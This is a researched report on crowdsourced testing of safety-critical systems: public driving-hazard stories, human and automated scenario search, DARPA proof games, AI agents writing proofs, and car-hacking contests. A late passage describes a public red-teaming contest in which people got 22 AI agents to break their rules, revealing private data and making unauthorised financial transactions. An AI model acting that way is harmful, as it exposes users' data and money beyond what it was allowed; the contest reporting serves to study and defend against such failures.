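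Khastgir also warned against treating the number of scenarios as the goal and said that no single set suits every system. Safety Pool stores its scenarios at the logical level, as ranges of values, and uses algorithms to pick the values most likely to reveal a failure. This could suit public stories well, because a driver who can't remember whether the wheelchair was 15 m or 30 m away can still describe the hazard, and the algorithm can try different distances.

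### False memories, missing people and vague reports

D-RISK reports no check of its stories against police records, video or other witnesses. It also didn't try very hard to keep out made-up stories. According to Autocar, the team planned to clean up the data by hand and by computer, and thought made-up stories could be useful if they were plausible.

Accepting unverified stories is defensible when the goal is to find scenarios, because a test of whether a car avoids a table in the fast lane is just as informative if the table never existed. But the stories can't be used to estimate how often tables land in fast lanes, since some may be invented. For the same reason, DG Cities' early hope that public stories would help "validate other data sources" looks doubtful.

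Misremembering a speed does little harm if the logical scenario's speed range is wide enough to include the true one. Misremembering the order of events is worse, because "he pulled out and I braked" and "I braked and he pulled out" are different scenarios, and changing the speeds can't turn one into the other. People also can't report what they didn't notice. A driver who says a wheelchair came from nowhere may have missed it for five seconds while it was in plain view, when a good automated driver should have been slowing down.

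Video lets engineers estimate positions and timing without relying on a witness. Krzysztof Czarnecki's team at the WISE lab, a university laboratory, has a library of about a thousand driving videos from across North America, many of them crowdsourced, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Edge cases are the final frontier for self-driving vehicles* (2025). But only people with a camera running can contribute video, so most pedestrians and cyclists can offer only stories. A forward-facing dashcam also misses whatever comes from behind.

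Self-selection is harder to correct. D-RISK advertised its survey on social media, and POLIS's *Views sought on proposed regulatory framework and on traffic risk cases* (2021) carried the invitation to a network of cities and transport authorities. Of the respondents, 67.4% were men, about 60% were 55 or older, and only 7.4% were under 25. D-RISK weighted the opinion results to match the UK population by age and gender. Weighting can correct percentages, but it can't supply the experiences that underrepresented groups, such as young women who cycle to work, would have reported.

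The tour partly remedied this by reaching people who would never have clicked on an advert about self-driving cars. People who stop at a museum stand are still a selected group, and DG Cities noticed that the venue largely determined how people felt about the technology. Targeted recruitment, with the numbers checked while the survey is still open, would be a more direct remedy. In the wheelchair story, for instance, the wheelchair user might have described a blocked pavement that forced him into the road, which would give engineers a visible warning sign to include in the test.

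D-RISK relied mainly on its four questions to avoid vague reports. They covered the other road users' actions and the outcome, which people often leave out when telling a story casually. They didn't cover speed, distance, road layout or what the person could see. A few optional follow-up questions might have narrowed the ranges, though a longer form would probably have put some people off.

The Studio deals with vagueness by making users choose a road, place the actors and watch the result. If the wheelchair rolls out too late, the user can correct it immediately. However, users can only build what the menus contain. If the objects don't include a loose wheel, the motorist on the hill has to pick something else or give up, and the strangest stories are the most likely to be lost this way. A free-text box next to the editor would be a simple safeguard.

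### The sixfold improvement

D-RISK's best-known result is that its edge cases made self-driving cars six times better, but descriptions of what improved have changed over time. The press release that launched the company in April 2021 announced a sixfold improvement in the time its customers' cars took to detect high-risk events (dRISK, 2021). The company had trained the cars to recognise early signs of danger, such as the headlights of an oncoming car edging out from behind another vehicle, instead of waiting until the whole car was visible. D-RISK's report on the survey describes cars "reacting six times more quickly". A May 2022 release, printed by IoT Now (2022), describes a sixfold improvement in detecting that a collision will occur, compared with cars trained on traditional accident data.

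Detecting hazards faster is different from detecting more of them. If a car detects a hazard in 0.2 seconds instead of 1.2, it gains one second, which is about 14 m at 50 km/h. If it detects 60 hazards out of 100 instead of 10, it may not detect any of them faster. Neither sixfold improvement means six times fewer crashes, because a car can detect a hazard and then steer the wrong way, and it can avoid some hazards even when it detects them late.

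Journalists nevertheless turned the figure into a claim about safety, in two headlines that nothing in the release supports. Moran (2022) is headlined *Autonomous vehicles are six times safer than human driven ones*, but its first sentence compares the cars only with other self-driving cars that had conventional training. Traffic Technology Today's headline also said "six times safer" but didn't mention human drivers.

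The sixfold figure is also hard to trace to an experiment. The 2022 release attributes the findings to research in February and March of that year and cites a paper, Souflas, Lazzeretti and colleagues (2022), *Virtual Verification of Decision Making and Motion Planning Functionalities for Automated Vehicles*. But dRISK had published the same figure, along with a twofold gain in accuracy, about ten months before that research began. For the paper, researchers at Hitachi Europe and dRISK.ai turned real collisions and near misses into scenarios, ran them in the CARLA simulator, and improved a car's decision-making and motion-planning software until it met their safety requirements. The abstract doesn't include the sixfold figure. It covers how a car decides and moves, whereas spotting hazards is mainly the job of the perception software.

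Even if the figure is right, the improvement can't be credited to the public's stories. The 2022 library combined them with millions of hours of camera footage, hundreds of thousands of accident reports, and predictions of how systems might fail. When dRISK first announced the improvement in 2021, its list of sources didn't include public stories. A few hundred stories could still matter if they covered hazards missing from the other sources. To find out, the partners could have trained two copies of the same system, one with the stories and one without, and tested both on new cases. None of their published accounts describes such a comparison.

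That experiment would measure how useful the stories are for training. To measure their usefulness for testing, a developer could take a system that had passed conventional testing, run it through the scenarios from the 411 stories, and count the confirmed failures that the conventional tests had missed.

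## What do people acting in a test add that automated search does not?

A driver's story gives engineers a scenario to run, but a person who takes part in the test can watch how the driving software responds and change tactics. If an automated car brakes in time for a van that cuts in, the person driving the van can try again from the car's blind spot, or cut in and then stop. Computer programs can search for failures in a similar way, usually far more cheaply. No published study seems to have compared people with automated search on the same driving system and budget, so the case for human participants rests on separate experiments, most of them small.

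### Driving against the software

*CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents a simulator that Bi and Wang built at the Technical University of Munich for this kind of test. A person drives one virtual car with a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals. A motion planner, the part of the driving software that chooses a path and speed, drives another car on the same road.

The hard part is keeping time. The simulator updates both cars every 10 milliseconds so that the person's car responds smoothly, but the planner works in steps of 100 milliseconds and sometimes needs longer than that to compute a new path. If the simulator waited for it, the picture would freeze and nobody could drive normally. The simulator therefore works like this:

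1. It reads the person's controls and moves their car.
2. It moves the automated car along the latest path it has from the planner.
3. At every tenth update, if the planner is idle, it sends the planner both cars' positions and a short prediction, which assumes that the person will hold their speed and steering angle.
4. The planner computes a new path in the background. When the path is ready, the automated car joins it at the point nearest to its current position.
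5. The simulator waits until the next update is due. If it is running late, it stops drawing the picture for a moment to catch up, and if it falls too far behind, it resets its reference clock.

In a test with one automated car, simulated time was 1.48 milliseconds off real time at the end, compared with 402 milliseconds for a simple version without these measures. The largest gap during the run was 91 milliseconds according to the results table, or about 200 according to the text, compared with nearly two seconds for the simple version. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 m in 91 milliseconds, which might matter in a very close cut-in. The timing of individual updates was also fairly uneven, with an average error of 4.1 milliseconds on a 10-millisecond step.

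The simulator logs the position, speed and direction of every vehicle. It can convert a session into a scenario file for CommonRoad, a shared benchmark for motion planners, so that other teams can replay the encounter without the original simulator or driver. However, the file contains the path the person's car took, so that car no longer reacts in a replay. Starting its manoeuvre when the automated car reaches a set distance, as in the wheelchair test, would keep the timing right, but the car still would not respond to the planner's next actions as the person would have.

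In the experiments, a driver using the keyboard changed lanes suddenly, stopped in front of the automated car and blocked its path. A planner based on a standard car-following model stopped behind the driver's car, while one that compares many possible paths changed lanes. The simulator can therefore reveal differences between planners. However, Bi and Wang don't report how many failures the driver caused, and they didn't compare the driver with an automated search. The simulator also can't expose faults in perception, because the planner receives exact positions instead of camera images.

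### Driving by what the network sees

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes a rig at the University of Wuppertal used to find faults in perception. Two people control the same virtual car. One drives using only the output of a neural network that labels each part of the camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The other sees the normal picture and takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. An intervention suggests that the network missed something important, so the rig saves the last three seconds as an edge case.

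The researchers stopped the network's training early so that it would make many mistakes, and the instructor had to intervene every 3.34 km on average. They collected 1,500 images from 50 edge cases involving pedestrians and used them to replace 1,500 of the 5,100 images in the original training set. Then they fully trained new networks and tested them. Because the edge cases contained more pedestrians than the original images, they made a third training set with extra pedestrians but no edge cases.

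The pedestrian score in the table is the area that the network correctly labels as pedestrian, divided by the combined area of its label and the real pedestrian. A perfect score is 1.

| Training images | Pedestrian score in dangerous scenes | Pedestrian score in ordinary scenes | Average distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 | 7.7 km |
| Extra pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 | 7.5 km |
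| Edge cases from the rig | 0.568 | 0.538 | 13.8 km |

In dangerous scenes, extra pedestrians alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. In ordinary scenes, they worked slightly better than the edge cases. The more impressive-looking distances come from only 13, 21 and 11 interventions. Dividing the total distance by the number of interventions gives 9.3 km for the original images and 13.9 km for the edge cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dangerous test scenes were also edge cases from the same rig, so the networks may improve less on dangers that arise in other ways.

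People may also compensate for errors that would affect an automated planner. Kowol and colleagues noticed that their drivers learned to ignore false pedestrians that flickered up on the screen, because nothing had been there a moment earlier. A planner might have braked hard for them, and the rig would miss that fault. A follow-up paper, *survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023), used the rig to measure how long a network lasts in rain, fog or darkness before the instructor has to step in.

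Neither of these projects used an open crowd. The Wuppertal results come from two operators, and the Munich results from a single keyboard-driven car.

### Games for outsiders

In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, released a free game as a step towards software for an unmanned vessel it wanted to develop to track submarines. Dark Reading's *DARPA Asks Gamers To Test Submarine-Tracking Simulator* describes how players steered a surface vessel through commercial shipping to track a submarine that tried to evade them. They earned points for meeting objectives, and a website listed the leaders.

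This was a real open call, but the players were doing the vessel's job rather than testing software that did it. They could supply useful tactics for the designers to copy, but this doesn't reveal how an autonomous vessel fails. The article dates from the launch and contains no results. There seems to be no public account of whether any player's tactic was used in the vessel.

The US Army had a larger plan, called Early Synthetic Prototyping, in which soldiers everywhere would try out future equipment in an online game and modify it. In *Early Synthetic Prototyping*, Murray, Darken and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on Wingman, a proposed armed robotic vehicle. Their 24 players were also a small recruited group, all officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In sessions of two to three hours, the players used the vehicle to follow a convoy, attack a prison compound and defend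 a position.

The players found new uses for Wingman, such as carrying supplies, breaking through walls and drawing enemy fire away from troops. They also wanted a simpler controller, buttons for preset configurations, and a way to set a route for the vehicle to follow by itself. Murray and colleagues saw a much wider range of strategies in the attack scenario, where players fought other players. But the defence scenario also had live opponents and produced the least variety, so the mission probably mattered more than the live opponents.

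The study produced ideas for the Army's program office but no reported change to the vehicle. Since players controlled Wingman remotely, they were mostly testing its interface, not its ability to act alone. The game also produced at least one false problem when a vehicle got stuck on a small bush that the real one would have driven over.

The most open of the three games took place on the street. Freethink's *You win this street game by getting "hit" by a self-driving car* reports that the designer Daniel Coppen and the artist Tomo Kihara set up a camera and a pedestrian detector in Bristol for five days. Passers-by had to cross a play area without the detector recognising them as pedestrians. They could see what it detected on a large screen, and tried to fool it with cartwheels and disguises.

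Here members of the public tried to fool a working detector, and anyone who crossed without being recognised had found a failure. Winners could let the makers keep their anonymised footage, which the makers hoped to share with research institutions. The makers were still looking for institutions that wanted it, and they didn't know whether any carmaker used the same detector. The article doesn't say how many people won or whether anyone used the footage to improve a detector.

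### How automated search finds a crash

An automated search usually starts from a logical scenario, with a range for each parameter. The simplest method would be to try values at random, but most of them produce uneventful drives. A search is faster if it can tell which uneventful drives came close to a crash. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, use this score:

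danger = (number of collisions × a fixed bonus) − shortest time to collision

The time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Suppose one simulated cut-in has a shortest time to collision of 4 seconds and another has 1.2 seconds. Neither ends in a crash, but the second scores higher, so the search tries more cut-ins like it.

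The program starts with random candidates, runs each in the simulator and scores it. It then shifts each candidate's values towards that candidate's own best so far and towards the best in its group, and runs them all again. Each group contains candidates with similar values. Without the groups, all the candidates would tend to end up at the same crash.

Searching for danger alone can produce useless tests. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a car in the blind spot swerves straight into the car under test, which can't avoid the crash. They therefore also score how closely a scenario resembles recorded traffic, and a tester can choose how much weight to give each score. At a medium setting, the search found a much more useful failure. A car edged slowly over the lane line and then stopped, and a driving system called Interfuser ran into it, although moving slightly to the right would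 have avoided the collision.

Yan and colleagues tested five driving systems in six types of situation, with 1,000 scenarios for each combination and ten repetitions. On average, 27.2% of their scenarios ended in an accident, compared with 14.1% for an earlier program. The average depends heavily on the settings, and was 7.0% when the search looked only for natural traffic and 41.7% when it looked only for danger. These percentages count every scenario that ended in an accident, even when many accidents had the same cause.

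### Opponents that react, and scenarios from text

Programs can also react to the automated system during a test. Some control the other road users, much as a person does in CommonRoad-Game. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes several such methods. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm repeatedly chooses disturbances that push the system towards failure, favouring ones that are reasonably likely to happen. Other programs train opponents by trial and error and reward them when the automated car fails.

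The failures an artificial opponent finds depend on the moves it can make. *D4+* (2025) let a search for ways to make automated cars crash choose any pattern of acceleration and braking, and the search found hostile manoeuvres that the project's earlier, more restricted search had missed. A person might also have found these manoeuvres, but giving the program more freedom was enough to find them.

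Generated scenarios can also cause failures outside the simulator. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of two such scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, each run 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter while turning left in nine. These failures are serious, but both situations are familiar hazards that an expert would probably have thought to test anyway.

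Language models can write test scenarios from plain-language descriptions. *SPHINX* (2026) cites ChatScene, which finds code that matches a description and assembles it into a runnable simulation. Such a program could help convert the public's stories into simulations. Language models also weaken an old objection to automated search, repeated in *SPHINX*, that it finds failures only within a hand-designed space. A language model can suggest a loose wheel even if no engineer included wheels among the parameters. Variety is still a research goal, for example in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026).

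### Synthetic crashes and real ones

Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi's *Synthetic vs. Real* checks how closely generated crashes resemble real ones. It compares 1,049 simulated collisions from the public DeepScenario collection with 282 real collisions that companies testing self-driving cars reported to the Californian authorities. The comparison uses the five attributes that the researchers could extract from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

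| Share of collisions | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| In clear weather | 51% | 87% |
| In rain | 49% | 5% |
| Hitting the rear of a vehicle | 41% | 63% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |

The difference in weather mostly reflects how DeepScenario was set up, since it used sun and rain about equally often. It also had no fog, cyclists or roadworks. The real figures also depend on when and where companies choose to test. If they rarely drive in the rain, they will report few crashes in the rain.

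The 1,049 simulated crashes contained only 24 combinations of the five attributes. Seventeen of these also occurred among the real crashes, and the other seven were new, including some in which a car hit a pedestrian in the rain. The real crashes, though far fewer, contained 40 combinations, 23 of which did not occur in the simulation. The number of crashes is therefore a poor guide to their variety. Two crashes can share all five attributes and still have quite different causes, so the number of combinations isn't the number of faults.

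### Where people might have an advantage

People seem most likely to find something new when their options are not limited to a fixed list. A passer-by in the street game could use any costume, prop or movement they could think of. Someone playing CommonRoad-Game can only steer, accelerate and brake, and a program with the same controls could in principle make every move the person can. The person may still choose different moves from the program, perhaps because they remember an impatient driver who once forced them to brake. Only evidence from tests can show whether those choices expose faults that a good search would miss.

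Human opponents may not be more realistic than automated search. They know how people drive, but in a game they can't get hurt, and in Munich the driver was being aggressive on purpose. A search can at least measure how far its scenarios depart from recorded traffic. But recordings contain few very rare events, so a model trained on them may rate a strange but real manoeuvre as too unnatural to test.

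People and programs can both cause crashes that no car could avoid. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) find in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so fail it unfairly. A stopping-distance calculation like the one for the wheelchair would catch many of these cases, whether a person or a program produced them.

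Automated search is almost certainly cheaper per crash. In Wuppertal, two people drove for 411 minutes with the network trained on the original images and had 13 interventions, or about one hour of human work for each. Yan and colleagues' program took 1.2 seconds per scenario, not counting the simulation itself, and more than a quarter of its scenarios ended in an accident. The two projects tested different systems and counted different things, so these figures don't give a reliable ratio. The search did need several powerful servers and a program to restart software that had stopped responding, but a search can run all night on many computers at once, while people have to drive in real time. Human players will therefore rarely be worth the money unless they find failures that the search would miss.

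A search is also easier to repeat, because it stores the exact values of every scenario. A person never drives the same way twice, and a recording preserves only one version of what they did. Even with identical inputs, though, testers may infer too much from a result. Li and colleagues examined eight openly available driving systems for two properties: that a system which passes a difficult test also passes easier versions of it, and that a system which completes a manoeuvre from its starting point can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A car that copes with a tight cut-in may therefore fail a gentler one, so engineers need to test the neighbouring cases as well.

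Engineers could therefore combine the two methods. When a player makes the car fail, they could turn the manoeuvre into a logical scenario and use automated search to find out how widely the failure occurs. None of the projects described here reports doing this with a crowd.

### An experiment to settle the matter

A fair comparison would use one fixed version of a driving system in one simulator. Human players and the search program would have the same roads, vehicles and permitted moves, since otherwise one side might do better only because it had better controls. A second round could give each side its usual tools.

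Each group should have the same budget in money, because an hour of a person's time and an hour of computing aren't equivalent. The budget should cover pay, computing, preparation and staff time to check the results. For a crowd that supplements other testing, the most useful comparison has three groups that each spend half their budget on the same automated search. One group then spends the other half on more searching, another on players recruited through an open call, and the third on experienced test drivers. Comparing the players with the test drivers would show whether any benefit comes from outsiders or simply from having people in the test.

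Researchers would then need to check the crashes. They could rerun each one several times, discard those that don't recur, and calculate whether a car with the same brakes and steering could have avoided the rest. Engineers would trace the cause of each crash without knowing which group found it. If repairing one fault prevents 300 crashes, those 300 count as one failure. The engineers should also rate how much harm each failure could do and how often the situation that leads to it occurs on real roads.

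Suppose automated search finds 24 different failures with the first half of the budget. Spending the second half on more searching produces another 2,000 crashes but only three new failures, while spending it on a crowd produces 60 crashes and eight new failures. The crowd would then be the better supplement, despite causing far fewer crashes. If the test drivers also found eight new failures, the open call would have added nothing except perhaps a lower price. Results vary between crowds and between searches, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several of each before trusting a difference of five failures.

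## Can outsiders find faults in safety-critical software itself?

People who can't read code have helped to prove that programs lack certain faults, by solving puzzles in online games. DARPA, which also released the submarine game, funded these puzzle games between 2012 and 2015. Security researchers look for faults more directly by breaking into finished products, sometimes in public contests with cash prizes. So far, the contests provide much better evidence than the games that outsiders find faults a manufacturer has missed.

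### Why DARPA wanted players

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its allotted memory. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test checks only the inputs someone chose. But formal verification takes a lot of specialist labour. *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, by Dean, Guarino and colleagues, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) with about 9,000 lines of code. Verifying it took 11 person-years, plus nine more to develop the tools. At that rate, a 2008 version of the much larger Linux kernel would have taken about 11,000 person-years, and there were only an estimated 4,000 specialists worldwide.

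DARPA's Crowd Sourced Formal Verification programme tried to get round this shortage. According to DARPA's *CSFV* page, it aimed to find out whether large numbers of non-experts could verify software faster and more cheaply than conventional methods. Five teams built games for it, and anyone aged 18 or over could play. The programme mainly targeted common open-source software, most of which isn't safety-critical.

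### From code to a puzzle and back

The University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016), the final report on one team's work, describes a process with five steps:

1. An expert chooses a property and labels the library functions that matter to it.
2. Software converts the program into constraints, which are rules about what each variable may contain.
3. A game displays the constraints as a puzzle.
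4. The player's solution goes back into the code as annotations, which are labels on the variables.
5. A checker goes through the annotated program and confirms that it has the property, or lists the places where it may not.

The report illustrates Paradox, the last of the team's four games, with a level that represents this formula:

¬x₀ ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁)

The symbols mean "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The formula isn't tied to any specific code, but it could come from a program that must never put untrusted text, such as a stranger's input, into an operating-system command. Let x₀ be true if variable *a* may hold untrusted text, and x₁ be true if *b* may. The program uses *a* in a command, so *a* must not hold untrusted text, which gives ¬x₀. It also copies *a* into *b*, so if *a* may hold untrusted text then *b* may too, which gives ¬x₀ ∨ x₁.

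| x₀ | x₁ | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 2 |
| True | True | 1 |
| False | True | 0 |
| False | False | 0 |

The player sees variables in two shades of blue, with a red circle at each broken constraint. Changing x₀ to false clears both circles. The software then labels *a* as trusted, and the checker confirms that no statement in the program puts untrusted text into *a*.

Now suppose that another line stores a stranger's input in *a*. This adds the constraint x₀, which contradicts ¬x₀, so the player can't satisfy both. An expert then examines that line as a possible security fault. But a level may also go unsolved because nobody has found the solution yet.

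Two variables have four possible settings, and 50 have about a million billion. Automatic solvers can still handle 50 variables, so Paradox never gave people puzzles that small. In a large level, players painted over groups of variables and either set them all to the same value or ran one of two automatic solvers on them. Players contributed mainly by deciding where to use the solvers and in what order.

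### What the players achieved

More than 7,000 people played Paradox or its predecessor, Flow Jam, for over 7,500 hours and made more than 50,000 submissions. Elsewhere, the report gives 7,500 hours for Flow Jam alone, so the total may be higher, but either way the average was only about an hour per person. The submissions include partial solutions. Flow Jam's players had started about 100,000 levels but submitted only about 3,300 results before the team changed the process, so Paradox automatically submitted a player's work whenever the score rose.

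The University of Washington team's main achievement was proving that Hadoop-common never passes untrusted text to an operating-system command without first making it safe. Hadoop-common is 100,000 lines of Java from a widely used system for processing large data sets. The players' solutions supplied the annotations, and the checker accepted the result.

However, the team had already proved the same property by hand. That proof revealed five places where the program failed to check its input. A second manual proof, about how the program formats text, revealed another error. A third proof was fully automatic and didn't use the game. Experts therefore found the reported faults, and the players later helped to re-prove a program the team had already repaired.

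The team also tested whether game results save an expert's time. Two developers annotated Nexus, a 46,224-line program, until the checker could confirm that it contained no built-in passwords or keys. One started from the plain source code and the other from the players' results.

| Starting point | Developer's work | Waiting for the checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source code | 38 minutes | 7 minutes | 45 minutes |
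| Game results | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

The players' results contained all 23 annotations that the program needed, so the second developer only had to confirm them. With one program and one developer on each side, part of the difference could come from the developers themselves. The times also leave out the hours that people spent playing and the computing time needed to create the levels. (Dean and colleagues describe what is clearly the same trial but name the program as Hadoop.)

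Another experiment compared volunteers on the game's website with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers received ten cents per level, plus a bonus of 25 cents for every five minutes in which they kept improving their score, up to $1.25. Volunteers tended to reach their best score sooner within a session. But Mechanical Turk had far more people available and returned 10–20 solutions per level within 48 hours, while the website took a few weeks. The two groups also shared the top scores about equally, and paid workers were just as willing to accept a lower score temporarily to find a better solution, so the team preferred using paid workers.

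Paying players could easily use up the savings from the Nexus trial, though. The 41 minutes saved are worth about $31 at the $93,000 salary Dean and colleagues give for a software engineer, while twenty paid solutions to a single level could cost up to $27.

StormBound, another of the DARPA games, gives a better idea of what people added to automated tools. Its players looked for patterns in the values of a program's variables as it ran. Automated tools could initially complete 19% of the verification work. Improving the tools added 15 percentage points, and the players' patterns added another 15, bringing the total to 49%. These figures are for properties checked separately, not across the whole program. Only 2,048 of the 10,650 people who tried the game got far enough through the tutorials to contribute. Dean and colleagues, who include members of all five teams, call the programme's success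 "mixed".

### A test on aircraft software

In *Crowdsourcing Program Preconditions via a Classification Game*, Fava, Shapiro and colleagues applied one of the games to TCAS, a 173-line C program that warns a pilot about a nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. One of its safety rules is that it must never recommend the manoeuvre that leaves less separation between the two aircraft.

Players of the game, Binary Fission, looked for preconditions, which are statements about a function's inputs that, when true, guarantee that the program obeys its safety rules. Each dot in the game represented one set of inputs and was coloured according to whether those inputs had led to a safe result. Players separated the colours with filters, which were simple comparisons such as whether the other aircraft was higher. Any chain of filters that left only safe inputs became a candidate precondition, and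 a checking program then searched for a counterexample to it.

Nearly 1,000 players produced 3,108 candidate preconditions for seven functions. Only 191 passed the check, but they included at least one for six of the functions. An automated classifier called DTInv, working from the same data, produced none that passed. The valid preconditions covered 54% of the safe inputs that the researchers had held back for one function, 20–37% for four others and none for the sixth.

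The players and DTInv had different tools, so this is a less clear win for people over a program than it looks. Players combined ready-made comparisons and could use no more than five in a chain. DTInv built its own and could make much longer chains, and it seems to have fitted its training data too closely. A program with the game's filters, length limit and scoring rule would have made a fairer comparison. The result is also about finding preconditions for a proof, not finding faults.

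### What a checked proof covers

The 94% of TCAS candidates that failed only used some computing time. A proof can be very hard to find, but a program can check it, so nobody needs to know whether the person who supplied it was skilled or honest. A hostile player could waste the project's time but couldn't get a false proof accepted unless the checker was faulty. By contrast, staff have to judge for themselves whether a driver's story is worth simulating.

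The games also kept the code secret. SRI International's *Crowd-Sourced Help with Emergent Knowledge for Optimized Formal Verification (CHEKOFV)* (2016) explains that DARPA didn't let players see even small pieces of the source code, and that the puzzles had to be designed so nobody could reconstruct it. Manufacturers would probably welcome this secrecy, but it removes one of the main reasons for asking outsiders. Someone who sees only coloured dots can't notice that the safety rules omit a danger. For instance, the TCAS rules compare the altitudes the program receives, and no player could have asked what happens when one of those altitudes is wrong.

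A proof covers only the property someone wrote down, and it relies on assumptions about everything around the program. The Hadoop proof rules out one kind of attack but doesn't show that the program never loses data. If the expert forgets to label a library function that needs trusted text, the checker won't detect the omission.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what can remain after verification. The blogger had an AI agent attack a file-compression program whose main functions had been through formal verification. In more than 105 million automated test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find one in the underlying software that the program needs in order to run, and a crash in a part that nobody had verified.

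### AI systems now write the proofs

DARPA's programme depended on people solving problems that automated tools could not. Dean and colleagues supported this idea with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer every question about what other programs do. But the theorem doesn't show that people do any better, and a tool can be very useful without answering every question.

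Much like the players, AI agents now propose answers for a checker to accept or reject. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent one lemma (a smaller theorem used in larger proofs) at a time. When the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the exact error and tried again, up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs in which several tasks share memory. Earlier automated systems had proved about 12–48% of the theorems in mostly easier collections. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but the checker makes the agent's proofs equally trustworthy either way.

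Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that students use. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in the 6,657 lines of code. Some would have crashed the kernel. The researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But a checker checked the 1.6 million lines of proof, so they didn't have to inspect it themselves. The seL4 and xv6 proofs cover different properties, so their times don't give an exact speed-up, but the saving in specialist labour is evidently very large.

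The xv6 proof doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond or that one program can't spy on another, and it assumes that the researchers' model of the hardware is right. A control computer that stops responding could satisfy a theorem of this kind and still cause an accident.

Agents also struggle with whole projects. In the benchmark *Vero* (2026), where they must write both programs and proofs, the best agent fully solved 27 of 43 projects. It met more than 80% of the individual specifications but often failed to keep a large project consistent. Still, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an almost fully automated AI process produced over 1,200 checked theorems for three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

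Recruiting thousands of puzzle players to find proofs would now be hard to justify. Outsiders might be more useful in deciding what to prove, which the games left to experts. A nurse who has seen an infusion pump restart at the wrong dose could suggest a property that the pump's programmers never wrote down.

### Contests to break into cars

Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in which security researchers attack car equipment and chargers for prize money. The organisers pay mainly for zero-days, which are faults that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. They paid $886,250 for 49 zero-days in 2025 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results*, 2025) and $1,047,000 for 76 in 2026 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). The average payment per fault fell from about $18,100 to $13,800.

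The total also depends on who enters and what they attack, so the increase from 49 to 76 doesn't show that cars became less secure. It counts zero-days rather than successful break-ins. Childs reports that on the first day in 2026 there were 30 entries, at least one of which failed, and the organisers counted 37 zero-days. Some entries must therefore have used several faults. Successful attacks can also use faults that were already known. In 2025, one team earned $12,500 for breaking into a Tesla home charger through a known fault.

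Few of the faults that the organisers describe have an obvious connection to physical safety. On the last day of the 2025 contest, other researchers broke into entertainment units made by Alpine and Kenwood. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026) reports that year's findings in software-defined vehicles, entertainment systems and charging equipment. An entertainment unit doesn't steer or brake, but a fault in one could be dangerous if it gave an attacker access to the systems that do. A charger carries enough power to start a fire. The published totals don't separate faults that could injure someone from those that couldn't, so they can't be treated as counts of safety hazards.

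Even so, these contests come closer than the DARPA games or the public's anecdotes from the road to showing that a crowd finds what a conventional campaign misses. A zero-day is by definition unknown to the manufacturer, and the researcher has to make the attack work on a real device. The participants are specialists, though, so the results are little evidence of what the general public could find. The contests also don't show what the manufacturers' own security teams would have found with another million dollars.

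A manufacturer can instead offer rewards all year round. It then has to give researchers legal protection and sort through large numbers of poor or machine-written reports, which a live demonstration largely avoids.

### Contests against AI agents

Public contests have also targeted AI agents that carry out tasks such as answering email or making payments. In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The agents revealed private data and carried out unauthorised financial transactions, among other things. These failures are serious, but they mostly threaten privacy and money rather than life.

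The 60,000 successes certainly represent fewer than 60,000 different weaknesses, because participants tend to reuse what works and one approach may succeed against several agents. As with simulated crashes, a developer would need to group the successes by cause.

Agents are also harder to retest than most software, because they can respond differently to the same input. If an attack works 2% of the time, a developer who repeats it once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail, even if nothing has been fixed. Repeating it 100 times gives an 87% chance of at least one success. Contest organisers should therefore keep a fixed version of each agent and report how often an attack works.

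## How are crowd reports and crowd judgements checked?

When outsiders report faults, project staff have to work out which reports are true, new and serious. *AI Bug Bounty in 2026* cites figures from HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for security reports, showing that only about a quarter of such reports identify a real vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could use). Staff need quick ways to discard the rest, but any quick method will sometimes discard a real fault too.

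One of the fullest public records of how crowd reports are checked comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, including some in cars. The program isn't itself safety-critical, but a carmaker that invited reports from the public would need to check them in much the same way.

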